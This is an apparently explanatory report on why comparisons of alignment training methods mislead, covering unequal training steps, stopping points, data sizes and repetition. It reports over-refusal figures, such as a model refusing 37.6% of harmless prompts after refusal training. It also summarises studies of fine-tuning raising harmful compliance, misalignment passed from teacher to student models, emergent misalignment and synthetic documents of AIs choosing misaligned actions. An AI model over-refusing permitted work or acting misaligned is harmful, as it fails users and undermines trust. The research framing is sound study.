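| MATH-500 | 77.8 | 90.5 | 90.6 ± 1.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5 | 42.2 | 42.0 ± 1.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 61.8 | 69.3 | 71.5 ± 0.3 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 64.2 | 54.3 | 58.2 ± 2.3 |
| HaluEval (detecting false statements) | 54.7 | 76.0 | 72.0 ± 0.7 |

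The two models match on mathematics and coding but differ by two to four points on the other tests, with each model ahead on some. On IFEval, the loss would be ten points by one measurement and six by the other. Variation between random seeds may explain part of that gap, since the ± figures are standard deviations and Ren and colleagues give a single result for the short run. The experiment shows that the substitution can matter, but not that it biases results in one direction.

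### Losses that reverse as training continues

The same eight-epoch run shows how much a result can change with the stopping point. These are averages over three seeds:

| Step | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 |
| 20 | 68.2 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 |
| 80 | 90.6 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 |
| 160 | 93.4 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 61.7 |
| 320 | 94.9 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 |
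| 640 | 95.3 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 |

The IFEval score is down 28.6 points at step 20 and 6.0 points at step 80, but up 4.2 points at step 640. The training data contained no alignment material, so the run resembles a benign control. Stopping such a control at step 80 would suggest that further training harms instruction following, while stopping it at step 640 would suggest that further training improves it.

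The dip comes very early. By step 20, the run had received only about 1% of its total H. The model had learned to write at length before it could reason well. Its average IFEval response grew from 3,700 tokens to 28,300, close to the limit of 32,768. Part of the dip probably comes from responses that hit the limit before reaching an answer.

A smaller dose can therefore appear to do more damage than a larger one. When Ren and colleagues repeated the one-epoch run at a fifth of the learning rate, IFEval fell to 40.5 instead of 54.3. Both runs had the same number of steps, but the lower learning rate left the model at an earlier stage of the dip.

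Short runs are misleading in this setting, but longer training did not always reverse the losses. Granite-4.1-8B-Base fell from 55.2 to 26.5 on IFEval and had recovered only to 42.3 by the end. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the smallest Qwen3 model trained, finished with small gains or losses. Even Qwen3-14B-Base deteriorated late in a 16-epoch run at a constant learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴, including in mathematics. All of these models started without instruction training, so an already aligned model might respond differently.

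Longer training with the chains of thought improved the reasoning scores but made the model less safe, so no stopping point was best on both measures. Between the start and step 640, the share of harmful requests that drew a fully harmful answer rose from 20.0% to 53.7%. When the model was trained on the same problems without the chains of thought, the share reached only 23.3%.

### Conflicting findings on epochs and harm

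Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that datasets of different sizes get different numbers of training steps when the batch size and number of epochs are fixed, as in the opening example.

They also point out that earlier papers disagree about whether more epochs make a fine-tuned model more harmful. Qi and colleagues found a small decrease in harmfulness between one and five epochs, while Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, found that it generally increased with more epochs.

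The two experiments used different data and settings. Qi and colleagues trained on Alpaca. After one, three and five epochs, the rates of highly harmful answers were 16.1%, 16.7% and 13.0% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 31.8%, 27.3% and 23.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first Llama figure matches their result for a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 128, so they probably used those settings throughout. Lyu and colleagues trained the same Llama model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴. That rate is five times as high, so an epoch is a very different amount of training in each paper.

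Fraser and colleagues then ran the test themselves on Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They cut two harmless instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, to 14,624 examples each and trained for five epochs with five seeds. In all four combinations of model and data, harmfulness rose well above the original level and then either kept rising or stayed constant. Results varied considerably between seeds. After four epochs on Dolly, one Llama model fulfilled 73% of harmful requests and another fulfilled 82%. The three-point fall that Qi and colleagues saw in Llama-2 is small compared with this nine-point range, although the models and tests differ.

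Safety measures inside OpenAI's fine-tuning service are another possible cause of the larger fall in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through the service and found that it became less harmful than the original, which they attribute to such measures. The bills from that experiment also show that runs with the same number of steps can use different numbers of tokens. The two datasets had equal numbers of examples, but training cost $37.95 per model on Dolly and $17.42 on Alpaca, because Dolly's examples are longer.

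Later evidence is also mixed. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), training small models for more than one epoch seldom changed how often they complied with harmful requests in English. In some other languages they complied less, which the researchers think may be because the models had become less capable. *Do as I do (Safely)* (2024) found that more epochs on benign data improved task accuracy while harm stayed at a similar level, but under two other prompting strategies both fell. A fall in harmful answers may therefore mean that a model has lost the ability to answer.

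In all of these experiments, most of the damage came in the first epoch. In the Llama-2 test, the rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1% in one epoch and then changed by about three percentage points over the next four. Comparing one epoch with five may therefore introduce less bias than comparing half an epoch with one, although Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that this does not hold at every learning rate.

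### Methods that learn at different speeds

Two methods trained for the same number of steps can be at different stages of learning when the run stops. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, a study of how a misaligned "teacher" model passes its misalignment to a "student" through harmless-looking data. They compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with two forms of distillation, in which the student learns from the teacher's probabilities.

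In SFT, the teacher wrote answers to 240 harmless prompts, up to five for each. A filter removed any misaligned answers, and the student learned to imitate the rest. In on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own answers and the teacher only scored them. For a student answer x₁, …, x_N, the quantity to minimise is

Σ [log p_student(xᵢ) − log p_teacher(xᵢ)],

where each probability is conditional on the prompt and the tokens before xᵢ. Training makes a token less likely if the student favours it more than the teacher does, and more likely in the opposite case. The student never sees text that the teacher wrote. In off-policy distillation, the student reads the teacher's answers and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token.

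Askin and colleagues gave all three methods the same prompts, batch size, number of steps and number of epochs, and tuned the learning rate separately for each. The table shows the percentage of Llama-3.1-8B's responses that were misaligned but coherent, averaged over teachers and test topics:

| Method | After epoch 1 | After epoch 2 | After epoch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 31.9 | 33.0 | 33.5 |
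| On-policy distillation | 34.8 | 40.8 | 42.2 |
| Off-policy distillation | 40.2 | 43.0 | 43.5 |
| Gap between on-policy distillation and SFT | 2.9 | 7.8 | 8.7 |

On-policy distillation looked almost as mild as SFT after one epoch but was nearly nine points worse after three. With teachers misaligned on tutoring, the two methods were nearly equal after one epoch (44.9% and 45.1%) and almost 12 points apart after three. SFT had nearly finished changing by the end of the first epoch, while on-policy distillation was still transferring misalignment. One plausible reason is that the student's early answers are still aligned and give the teacher little to reinforce.

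The gap between on-policy and off-policy distillation shrank from 5.4 points to 1.3 over the same period. The final difference is too small to rank them, because another table in the paper gives final averages of 41.2% for on-policy and 39.9% for off-policy. SFT is clearly lowest in both tables.

The effect of the stopping point also depends on the model. On Qwen3-14B, the gaps between on-policy distillation and SFT are about 9, 9 and 10 points when the published results are averaged over the four kinds of teacher. An experiment on Qwen3-14B alone would have suggested that the stopping point barely mattered.

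### Three stopping rules

Researchers can stop training every arm after the same number of steps, train each arm until its scores level off, or stop each arm when it reaches the same score on the target behaviour.

| Stopping rule | Question it answers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | What does each method do in a run of this length? | A slow method looks less effective and less costly than it would after longer training |
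| Convergence | Where does each method end up? | Side effects may keep changing after the target behaviour has settled |
| Equal success on the target | What does the same improvement cost under each method? | Some methods may never reach the chosen level, and the result depends on how researchers measure success |

Equal steps suits a developer whose training schedule is fixed. For measuring a tax it is risky. In this invented example, two safety methods train a model that starts by fulfilling 40% of harmful requests and scores 70 in mathematics:

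| Method and steps | Harmful requests fulfilled | Mathematics | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method P, 100 steps | 10% | 66 | 4 |
| Method Q, 100 steps | 30% | 69 | 1 |
| Method P, 400 steps | 5% | 64 | 6 |
| Method Q, 400 steps | 10% | 63 | 7 |

Q needs 400 steps to bring harmful answers down to 10% and loses seven points in the process, while P needs 100 steps and loses four. Q appears to have a quarter of P's tax at 100 steps only because it has done so little by then. The same was true of Xie and colleagues' LoRA run on the original refusals.

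An undertrained arm can also hide a loss of safety. *DataRx* (2026) fine-tuned models for particular tasks and found that a higher learning rate generally improved task accuracy. The paper suggests that earlier studies may have underestimated the safety risks because they used low learning rates and models that were unusually safe to begin with. If a low rate also keeps the model from learning the task well, the reported safety loss is for a model that few developers would want to release.

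Training to convergence avoids this problem, but researchers must choose which score has to level off. In the Qwen3-14B run, MATH-500 gained only 1.9 points after step 160, while IFEval gained 6.7, rising from below its original level to above it. A defence can also look permanent when it only delays the harm. The defence in *BLOCK-EM* held for one epoch, but misalignment eventually returned when training continued.

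Comparing models at equal task success is the most direct way to compare taxes, and it can reverse a conclusion reached at equal steps. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) trained models to write insecure code for 40 steps and saved a checkpoint every five. On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before emergent misalignment appeared. Seven runs were broadly misaligned at step 40, but in five of them, stopping earlier avoided the misalignment completely while keeping at least 90% of the task performance.

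That result probably makes early stopping look better than it is, because the researchers chose the safe checkpoints using the misalignment scores. To compare methods fairly, they would have to fix the level of task success in advance and accept whatever side effects they found there. The chosen checkpoint may also come from the middle of a decaying learning-rate schedule, in which case a new run that completes its schedule at that step gives a better estimate of the tax.

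When matching steps is the only practical rule, a few longer runs can test whether the result depends on it. *Safety Offset Learning* compared its datasets at 300 steps, then extended selected runs to 1,000 to see whether the loss of safety persisted. With 1,000 examples and a batch size of 4, those run lengths are 1.2 and 4 epochs.

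## Unequal amounts of data

Two arms can be trained for the same number of update steps but on very different amounts of text. Datasets that a paper describes as equal in size may match on only one of several measures of size.

### Four ways to count training data

A safety dataset pairs prompts with responses, so "the same amount of data" can mean four things:

- With equal prompts, both arms train on the same requests, or at least on the same number of them.
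- With equal examples, both have the same number of prompt–response pairs. This differs from equal prompts when a dataset has several responses to one prompt. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, turned 465 harmful requests into 1,539 refusal examples for a small Portuguese-language model.
- With equal response tokens, both have the same amount of text to imitate.
- With equal total tokens, the prompts count too, and the arms use about the same compute.

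Suppose one arm trains on 1,000 refusals of 200 tokens and another on 1,000 reasoned answers of 1,000 tokens. Both use the same prompts, which average 100 tokens.

| What is equal | Refusals | Reasoned answers | Response tokens (refusals / answers) | Total tokens (refusals / answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200,000 / 1,000,000 | 300,000 / 1,100,000 |
| Response tokens, with more refusals | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 / 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 / 1,100,000 |
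| Total tokens, with more refusals | 3,667 | 1,000 | 733,000 / 1,000,000 | 1,100,000 / 1,100,000 |
| Response tokens, with fewer answers | 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 / 200,000 | 300,000 / 220,000 |

Matching response tokens takes 5,000 refusals, but matching total tokens takes only 3,667, because each added refusal also adds a prompt. Longer prompts widen this difference. If the prompts averaged 1,000 tokens, matching total tokens would take 1,667 refusals, while matching response tokens would still take 5,000.

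New prompts would add variety, and extra epochs would add repetition. Writing five refusals to each existing prompt keeps the prompts equal, but it adds little information if the refusals are nearly identical. Cutting the other arm to 200 answers avoids these problems but loses coverage of 800 prompts.

An arm that runs DPO on 1,000 preference pairs trains on about twice as many response tokens as an arm that runs SFT on the better response from each pair, because each pair has two responses. Both arms still have the same number of prompts and examples. Giving the SFT arm another 1,000 examples would equalise the response tokens, but it would then have twice as many prompts as the DPO arm.

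The number of pairs can also overstate how much text a dataset contains. For InstructGPT's reward model, Ouyang and colleagues asked people to rank four to nine responses to each prompt. Ranking K responses produces K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine responses make 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. The 33,000 prompts therefore yield roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs. When the researchers shuffled the pairs and treated them as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Processing all of a prompt's pairs together prevented this.

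### How much data size explained in ThinkSafe

Researchers often train each rival method on the dataset from its original paper. This tests each method as its inventors intended, but the datasets may differ greatly in size. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared safety methods for reasoning models this way, then repeated one comparison with matched prompts.

In ThinkSafe, a reasoning model writes its own safety data. When a prompt was harmful, Lee and colleagues told the model so and instructed it to refuse, then recorded its reasoning and refusal. For harmless prompts, they recorded its ordinary answers. They removed any response that a separate safety classifier flagged as unsafe and trained the model on the rest. SafePath, one of the rival methods, trains the model only to begin its reasoning about harmful prompts with the words "Let's think about safety first".

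These are the results for Qwen3-8B. The failure rate is the average of four percentages: harmful answers on three safety tests, and refusals of harmless prompts (over-refusal) on a fourth.

| Method | Unique examples | Epochs | Failure rate | Mean reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | None | 19.57 | 76.08 |
| SafePath | 400 | 4 | 20.65 | 78.64 |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 5 | 23.00 | 77.98 |
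| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 5 | 15.44 | 78.59 |
| SafeKey | 1,000 | 5 | 17.33 | 78.91 |
| SafeChain | 40,000 | 3 | 29.44 | 78.68 |
| ThinkSafe | About 40,000 | 3 | 4.50 | 78.42 |

ThinkSafe had about a hundred times as many examples as SafePath. Every arm used a batch size of 8, so SafePath took 200 update steps and ThinkSafe about 15,000. SafePath finished slightly worse than the original model, so a reader of this table could reasonably conclude that SafePath doesn't work on Qwen3-8B.

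Lee and colleagues then retrained SafePath on ThinkSafe's prompts:

| Qwen3-8B | SafePath, original data | SafePath, ThinkSafe's prompts | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, HarmBench | 35.22 | 21.76 | 9.14 |
| Harmful answers, StrongReject | 6.71 | 2.24 | 0.32 |
| Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | 39.45 | 20.00 | 7.35 |
| Over-refusal, XSTest | 1.20 | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| Failure rate (mean) | 20.65 | 11.50 | 4.50 |
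| Gap from ThinkSafe | 16.15 | 7.00 | |

With the larger prompt set, SafePath's failure rate fell from 20.65 to 11.50, and its gap from ThinkSafe shrank from 16.15 points to 7.00. The mismatch in training sets therefore accounted for 57% of the original gap. Lee and colleagues call these averages harm rates, but they include over-refusal. Excluding it raises the share to 58%. SafePath's reasoning score barely changed, at 78.39.

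ThinkSafe still won, but by much less than in the main results. The 57% also combines two effects, because the larger prompt set brought both more variety and many more update steps. Response tokens remain unmatched, since SafePath trains on a short cue and ThinkSafe on a whole chain of thought and answer. That mismatch may explain part of the remaining seven points, but removing it would turn SafePath into a different method.

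STAR-1, SafeKey and DirectRefusal each had only 1,000 training examples, and Lee and colleagues did not retrain them on more. ThinkSafe's lead over these methods may therefore be partly due to its larger dataset, though nobody has shown this. On an 8-billion-parameter R1 model, ThinkSafe did worse than STAR-1 despite having more data, with a failure rate of 19.09 compared with 13.59.

The SafeChain arm was nearly matched from the start. It used the same prompts and number of epochs as ThinkSafe, but its responses came from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Its final failure rate was 29.44, well above the original model's. The amount of data can't explain that difference, so the responses must be the cause.

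Filtering can also leave arms with unequal amounts of data even if they started with equal prompts. Lee and colleagues tested a version of ThinkSafe without the instruction to refuse. They sampled five responses to each prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. A prompt that the model answers safely with probability p therefore survives with probability p⁵. If the model answers safely 95% of the time, the prompt survives 77% of the time, but if it answers safely half the time, the prompt survives only 3% of the time. The filter therefore removes most of the prompts the model could have learned from. This arm had a failure rate of 21.3, compared with 4.5 for ThinkSafe, and the gap includes the effect of losing those prompts.

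### General data added to one arm

ThinkSafe's training set also includes thousands of harmless prompts with full answers, which DirectRefusal's lacks. Qwen3-8B refused 37.6% of harmless test prompts after training on DirectRefusal, but only 1.2% after training on ThinkSafe. Adding the same harmless examples to DirectRefusal might have closed much of that gap.

Menezes and colleagues found evidence that general data has this effect. They trained an early version of their model on 1,539 refusals, 145 helpful answers to benign requests and 200 general instruction examples. It refused all 16 harmful test prompts, but also 17 of the 34 harmless ones. A version with 1,700 general examples refused 14 of the harmful prompts and only 8 of the harmless ones.

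In a more careful follow-up experiment, they kept the 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers fixed and added enough general data to make up between 10% and 60% of the mix. Over-refusal fell from 32.4% at a 10% share to 5.9% at 50%, then rose to 11.8% at 60%. That rise may be noise, because it amounts to only two of the 34 test prompts and each share had only one training run.

Menezes and colleagues describe the share of general data as the single variable in this experiment, but the total number of examples changed too. With 1,819 other examples held fixed, a 10% share requires about 2,020 examples in all and a 60% share about 4,550. The number of update steps therefore more than doubled across the range. Holding the total fixed would have required cutting refusals as the general data grew. Neither design isolates the share completely, but if over-refusal fell in both, longer training could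 not be the whole explanation.

Developers also add general data to protect capabilities. An early and influential case is the pretraining text that Ouyang and colleagues mixed into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning. The model learned to maximise

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))] + γ E[log π(z)].

In the first expectation, x is a prompt, y is the model's response and r is the reward. The model being trained is π, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the supervised model, π_SFT. In the second expectation, z is a piece of pretraining text, so this term rewards the model for continuing to predict such text well. γ is the weight on this term, and setting it to zero gives ordinary PPO.

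The added text reduced the losses and lifted the model above GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense inference. The model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and on two reading-comprehension tests, DROP and SQuAD. Human raters' preferences hardly changed. Ouyang and colleagues also tried increasing β instead, but this lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on DROP and SQuAD.

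If a model trained this way shows only a small tax, the alignment method may do little damage, or the general text may have taught the model enough to offset the damage. Separating these explanations takes a control: a copy of the starting model that trains on the same general text for the same number of steps, without the reinforcement learning. These scores are invented:

| Invented case | Starting model | RL only | RL with general text | General text only |
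|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text prevents forgetting | 60 | 54 | 59 | 60 |
| The text teaches new skills | 60 | 54 | 59 | 64 |

Both cases show a tax of one point against the starting model. In the first, the general text has no effect by itself, so the combined method's tax really is only one point. In the second, training on the general text alone would have produced a score of 64, so adding the alignment training lowers the score by five points.

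InstructGPT was probably closer to the first case. Its reinforcement-learning stage used very little compute compared with GPT-3's pretraining, and GPT-3 probably learned little from a small amount of extra text of a kind it had already seen. The second case is a greater danger when the added data is better than what the model saw before, as worked mathematics solutions might be.

### Additive and replacement designs in pretraining

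Some alignment interventions mix alignment data into the hundreds of billions of tokens used for pretraining. An additive design adds this data to a normal run, while a replacement design also removes an equal amount of ordinary text to keep the total fixed.

| Design | Baseline arm | Intervention arm | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 500B ordinary tokens | 500B ordinary + 5B alignment | What happens if a developer adds this data to a planned run? |
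| Replacement | 500B ordinary tokens | 495B ordinary + 5B alignment | Are these 5B tokens better spent on alignment data or on ordinary text? |
| Additive with a neutral control | 500B ordinary + 5B neutral | 500B ordinary + 5B alignment | What does the alignment content itself do? |

The additive design tends to understate a capability tax, because the intervention arm gets more training. In the replacement design, the measured tax includes the effect of losing ordinary text, which is appropriate for a developer with a fixed budget. In the third design, the neutral data should resemble the alignment data in style. If it is just more ordinary text, the design becomes a replacement design with a budget of 505 billion tokens.

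Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used both designs in one experiment in *Alignment Pretraining*. They suspected that models learn to misbehave partly from training on text about AI systems that misbehave. To test this, they pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on web text, then trained them on longer, higher-quality documents in a shorter "midtraining" stage. In two arms, the models also trained on synthetic documents, including news stories, research papers and fiction, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chose well in one arm's documents and badly in the other's.

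Tice and colleagues measured misalignment with 4,174 questions, each offering an aligned and a misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the 2,671 questions drawn from articles. They wrote no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which were drawn from textbooks, so these questions show whether the effect extends to new scenarios.

| Arm | Pretraining tokens | Midtraining tokens | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
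|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | 500B | 50B | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 500B (453.5B unique) | 50B (46.6B unique) | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added | 500B + 5B | 50B + 0.5B | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 500B + 5B | 50B + 0.5B | 9% | 6% |

The filtered arm is a replacement design. Tice and colleagues removed text about AI and repeated the remaining text to make up the difference, so this arm has as many total tokens as the baseline but fewer unique ones. The two arms with synthetic documents are additive, and each processed 555.5 billion tokens, 1% more than the baseline's 550 billion.

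That extra 1% can't explain the alignment result, because the two additive arms were trained on the same amount of synthetic text about AI. Their rates of misaligned choices differed because of the content of the documents. The rates were 51% and 9% on the article questions, and 40% and 6% on the textbook questions.

The results were less clear after Tice and colleagues trained every arm as an assistant, using the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline still chose the misaligned action on 34% of article questions, and the arm with aligned documents chose it on 9%. But the arm with misaligned documents also chose it less often than the baseline. Some of the 25-point improvement may therefore come from training on many documents about AI decisions, whichever way the AI decided.

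The capability cost was modest. This table gives average scores on seven tests after the same assistant training:

| Arm | Synthetic tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | None | 49% |
| Filtered | None | 48% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 5.5B | 45% |
| Aligned documents in midtraining only | 0.5B | 47% |
| Aligned documents after midtraining | 0.5B | 47% |

The arm with aligned documents throughout lost four points on average, and 11 on each of two tests of everyday science and physical reasoning. This arm had as much ordinary text as the baseline, so a shortage of it can't be the cause. A replacement design would have removed 5.5 billion tokens of that text, or 1% of the total, which would probably have made the drop slightly larger.

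It is unclear whether the alignment content caused the loss. The arm with misaligned documents would be a useful control, but the main capability comparison omits it. If that arm also lost four points, the cause would be synthetic documents in general. Tice and colleagues suggest that a change in the order of the training data may also have contributed. Each run took about 20,000 H100 hours, which was too much compute for them to repeat runs with new seeds, so the natural variation between runs is unknown.

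The comparison of training stages also involves unequal data. The arm that received aligned documents after midtraining had one eleventh as many synthetic tokens as the arm that received them throughout. After assistant training, it chose misaligned actions only slightly more often (15.2% against 13.2%), which is more impressive given how much less alignment data it had. Its capability scores also fell less, but this could be due to either the timing or the smaller number of synthetic documents.

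### One method under both designs

*Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) used both additive and matched budgets to test "pre-pretraining", in which a model trains on artificial data before it sees any natural language. This raises the same problem of extra data in one arm, although it is not an alignment method. The data included sequences of nested brackets and the successive states of cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to a fixed rule. Earlier researchers had reported that such data helps a model learn language.

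In the additive experiments, a model with 336 million parameters trained on artificial data and then on a fixed amount of natural language. Training first on either bracket sequences or cellular automata improved its predictions of new text when it then trained on 50 million or 100 million tokens of natural language. At one billion tokens, the advantage disappeared for models with the best-performing starting weights.

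In the matched experiments, Stern and colleagues fixed the total compute budget and used 1%, 5% or, in one setting, 10% of it for pre-pretraining on artificial data. No kind of artificial data led to significantly better predictions of new text than using the whole budget on natural language. This held even when they allowed only 100 million tokens of natural language and the baseline had to repeat them. Small models did learn something useful from the artificial data, but less than they learned from repeated natural text.

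Stern and colleagues matched FLOPs rather than tokens in most of these experiments. Artificial data uses a much smaller vocabulary than natural language, which shrinks the model's output layer and reduces the compute needed per token. Equal token counts would therefore have given the pre-pretrained arms less compute. The output layer accounts for a smaller share of the compute in larger models, so they matched tokens for their largest, an 881-million-parameter model. The baseline trained on 50 billion tokens of natural language, and the other arms trained on 0.5 billion artificial tokens followed by 49.5 billion of natural language.

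An additive gain can also depend on how well the baseline is set up. Stern and colleagues reproduced an earlier experiment in which a model trained on 164 million tokens from cellular automata before about nine billion tokens of web text. The artificial data improved perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 5.4%. They then initialised the model's token representations with smaller random numbers. This change alone improved the baseline by 9.0%, and the results with and without the artificial data became indistinguishable, even though one arm still had extra training.

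The matched experiments also included a neutral control, ordinary web text from a different collection. At the smallest compute budget, Stern and colleagues found that spending 1% of the compute on computer code before the main training raised the average score on 22 language and reasoning tests from 0.088 to 0.104. Spending 5% on one kind of artificial data raised it to 0.108, and spending 1% on the control text raised it to 0.106. Without this control, the gains would have looked specific to code or artificial data.

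## Repeating the same data

Two arms can match in update steps, tokens and compute but differ in how often the model sees each example. With a batch size of 1, training for 128 epochs on 400 examples takes 51,200 steps, and so does a single epoch on 51,200 examples. A reader can't tell from the step count alone which one a paper used.

### More epochs on fewer examples

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared such runs directly. They started from Olmo3-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, three pretrained models without instruction training. The training data were long chains of thought written by other models, covering mathematics, coding, instruction following and conversation, with at most 10,000 tokens per example. They drew nested random sets of examples, doubling in size from 200 to 51,200, and trained on each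 for 1 to 256 epochs, up to a limit of 51,200 updates.

The batch size was 1 throughout. Every run started from the pretrained model and completed its own warm-up and cosine decay, so no result came from an unfinished schedule. Because the sets were random samples from one source, runs with the same number of updates also processed roughly the same number of tokens.

The table shows mean accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA after 51,200 updates. The last two columns show memorisation, measured as the percentage of tokens in the training responses that match the model's top prediction.

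| Epochs | Unique examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Memorised, Olmo3-7B | Memorised, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 | 75.7 | 76.6 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 | 84.1 | 88.5 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 | 92.2 | 96.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 | 98.0 | 99.9 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

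Olmo3-7B averaged 39% after 32 epochs on 1,600 examples, but only 17% after one epoch on 51,200. Its accuracy stayed level from 32 to 128 epochs. Both Qwen models peaked earlier and then declined, and by 128 epochs Qwen3-4B had lost most of its gain.

The small batch size probably doesn't explain why repetition did better. Ren and colleagues compared training on 2,500 examples for eight epochs with training on 20,000 examples for one, using a batch size of 32 and 640 steps both times. Qwen3-14B-Base scored 61.7% on AIME 2024 with the repeated examples and 48.0% with the larger set. On GPQA, it scored 59.9% and 46.8%, respectively.

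The choice of learning rate also worked against repetition. Kopiczko and colleagues tuned the rate for each model on the run with one epoch and 51,200 examples, then used that rate for the model's other runs. The repeated runs still performed better, so their advantage may be larger than reported with a rate tuned for them. But the decline of the Qwen models is hard to interpret, because a rate that suits 51,200 different examples may be too high for 400 examples repeated 128 times. A lower rate might have prevented some of the decline.

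### Learning to finish an answer

Much of the gain in accuracy may come from learning to stop. After one epoch on the largest set, Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its answers within the limit of 30,000 tokens. After 32 epochs, it finished 89%. A model that never reaches an answer gets no credit for its reasoning, so accuracy is the product of two rates:

accuracy = (share of answers finished) × (accuracy among finished answers).

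Kopiczko and colleagues report both rates for Olmo3-7B in a separate evaluation on GPQA, again at 51,200 updates:

| Epochs | Answers finished | Correct among finished | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.8% | 43.0% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 61.6% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| 16 | 98.6% | 40.6% | 40.0% |

When the one-epoch model finished an answer, it was right slightly more often than the 16-epoch model. This comparison favors the one-epoch model, because the questions it finished answering were probably easier. A more cautious estimate treats its unfinished answers as random guesses among the four options. The one-epoch model would then have scored 30.6%, so learning to finish would still account for about 17 of the 27 points gained.

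A developer benefits either way, since a model that never answers is useless. But the headline figures are much weaker evidence that repetition improves reasoning than they appear to be. Olmo3-7B learned about as well from solutions with wrong final answers as from correct ones, which again suggests that the examples mainly taught it how to lay out and conclude a long argument. Kopiczko and colleagues explain this result differently, saying that the wrong solutions probably came from harder problems, which may have been more instructive.

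### Memorisation as a stopping signal

Memorisation rose mainly with the number of epochs and depended little on dataset size. Accuracy levelled off as memorisation approached 100%, so Kopiczko and colleagues propose using memorisation to decide when to stop adding epochs. Measuring it takes little compute and no held-out data.

Choosing the number of epochs by validation loss, the usual signal, would have led to a very different choice. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts held-out examples, and it rose with more epochs even as benchmark accuracy improved. Both can rise together because the loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the reference token. A model that has become very confident in its own way of solving a problem gives low probability to a reference solution worded differently, even if the model's final answer is correct.

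The memorisation signal has no exact threshold. Qwen3-4B did best at 96.1% memorisation and had lost more than three points by 99.9%, so waiting for full memorisation would have meant training for too long. The signal may also work poorly on safety data. When every response is the same one-sentence refusal, a model could predict almost every training token after a few updates without having learned which requests to refuse. Memorisation also doesn't measure the loss of other skills.

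To test for such losses, Kopiczko and colleagues measured Olmo3-7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They compared training for many epochs on 200 examples with training for one epoch on increasingly large sets, using the same number of updates. Both lowered the score, but repetition lowered it less. They concluded that repetition offers a strictly better trade-off, which is a broad claim to base on one model and one test. They scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, without having the model write anything, so the test would not detect a loss of instruction following or of refusals. The model was also only pretrained, so it had no assistant training to forget.

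### The case for fresh examples

In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) recommend the opposite, adding fresh examples and stopping after about two epochs. They fine-tuned Qwen3 and Llama models on four datasets, called support, leasing, security and docs, from companies' production tasks.

One experiment compared fresh and repeated examples while keeping the total number of examples processed equal, such as 10,000 examples seen once and 5,000 seen twice. Fresh examples gave a lower validation loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average.

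Another experiment kept 5,000 examples fixed and trained for one, two, four or eight epochs, with a complete schedule for each run. In every setting, validation loss reached its lowest point by about two epochs and then rose. Scores on each task's own evaluation held steady or rose through eight epochs, but instruction-following accuracy on IFEval fell in about half the settings. In the worst case described, Qwen3-8B scored 0.78 on IFEval before this training, 0.73 after two epochs on the support dataset, and 0.34 after eight.

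The eight-epoch run took four times as many steps as the two-epoch run, so longer training, rather than repetition, could have caused some or all of that fall. A further test on the same model and dataset shows that the amount of training matters separately from repetition. After eight epochs, IFEval was 0.15 with a constant learning rate and 0.39 with the usual decay. Both runs repeated the data equally often, but the learning rate summed over all steps was roughly twice as high in the constant-rate run.

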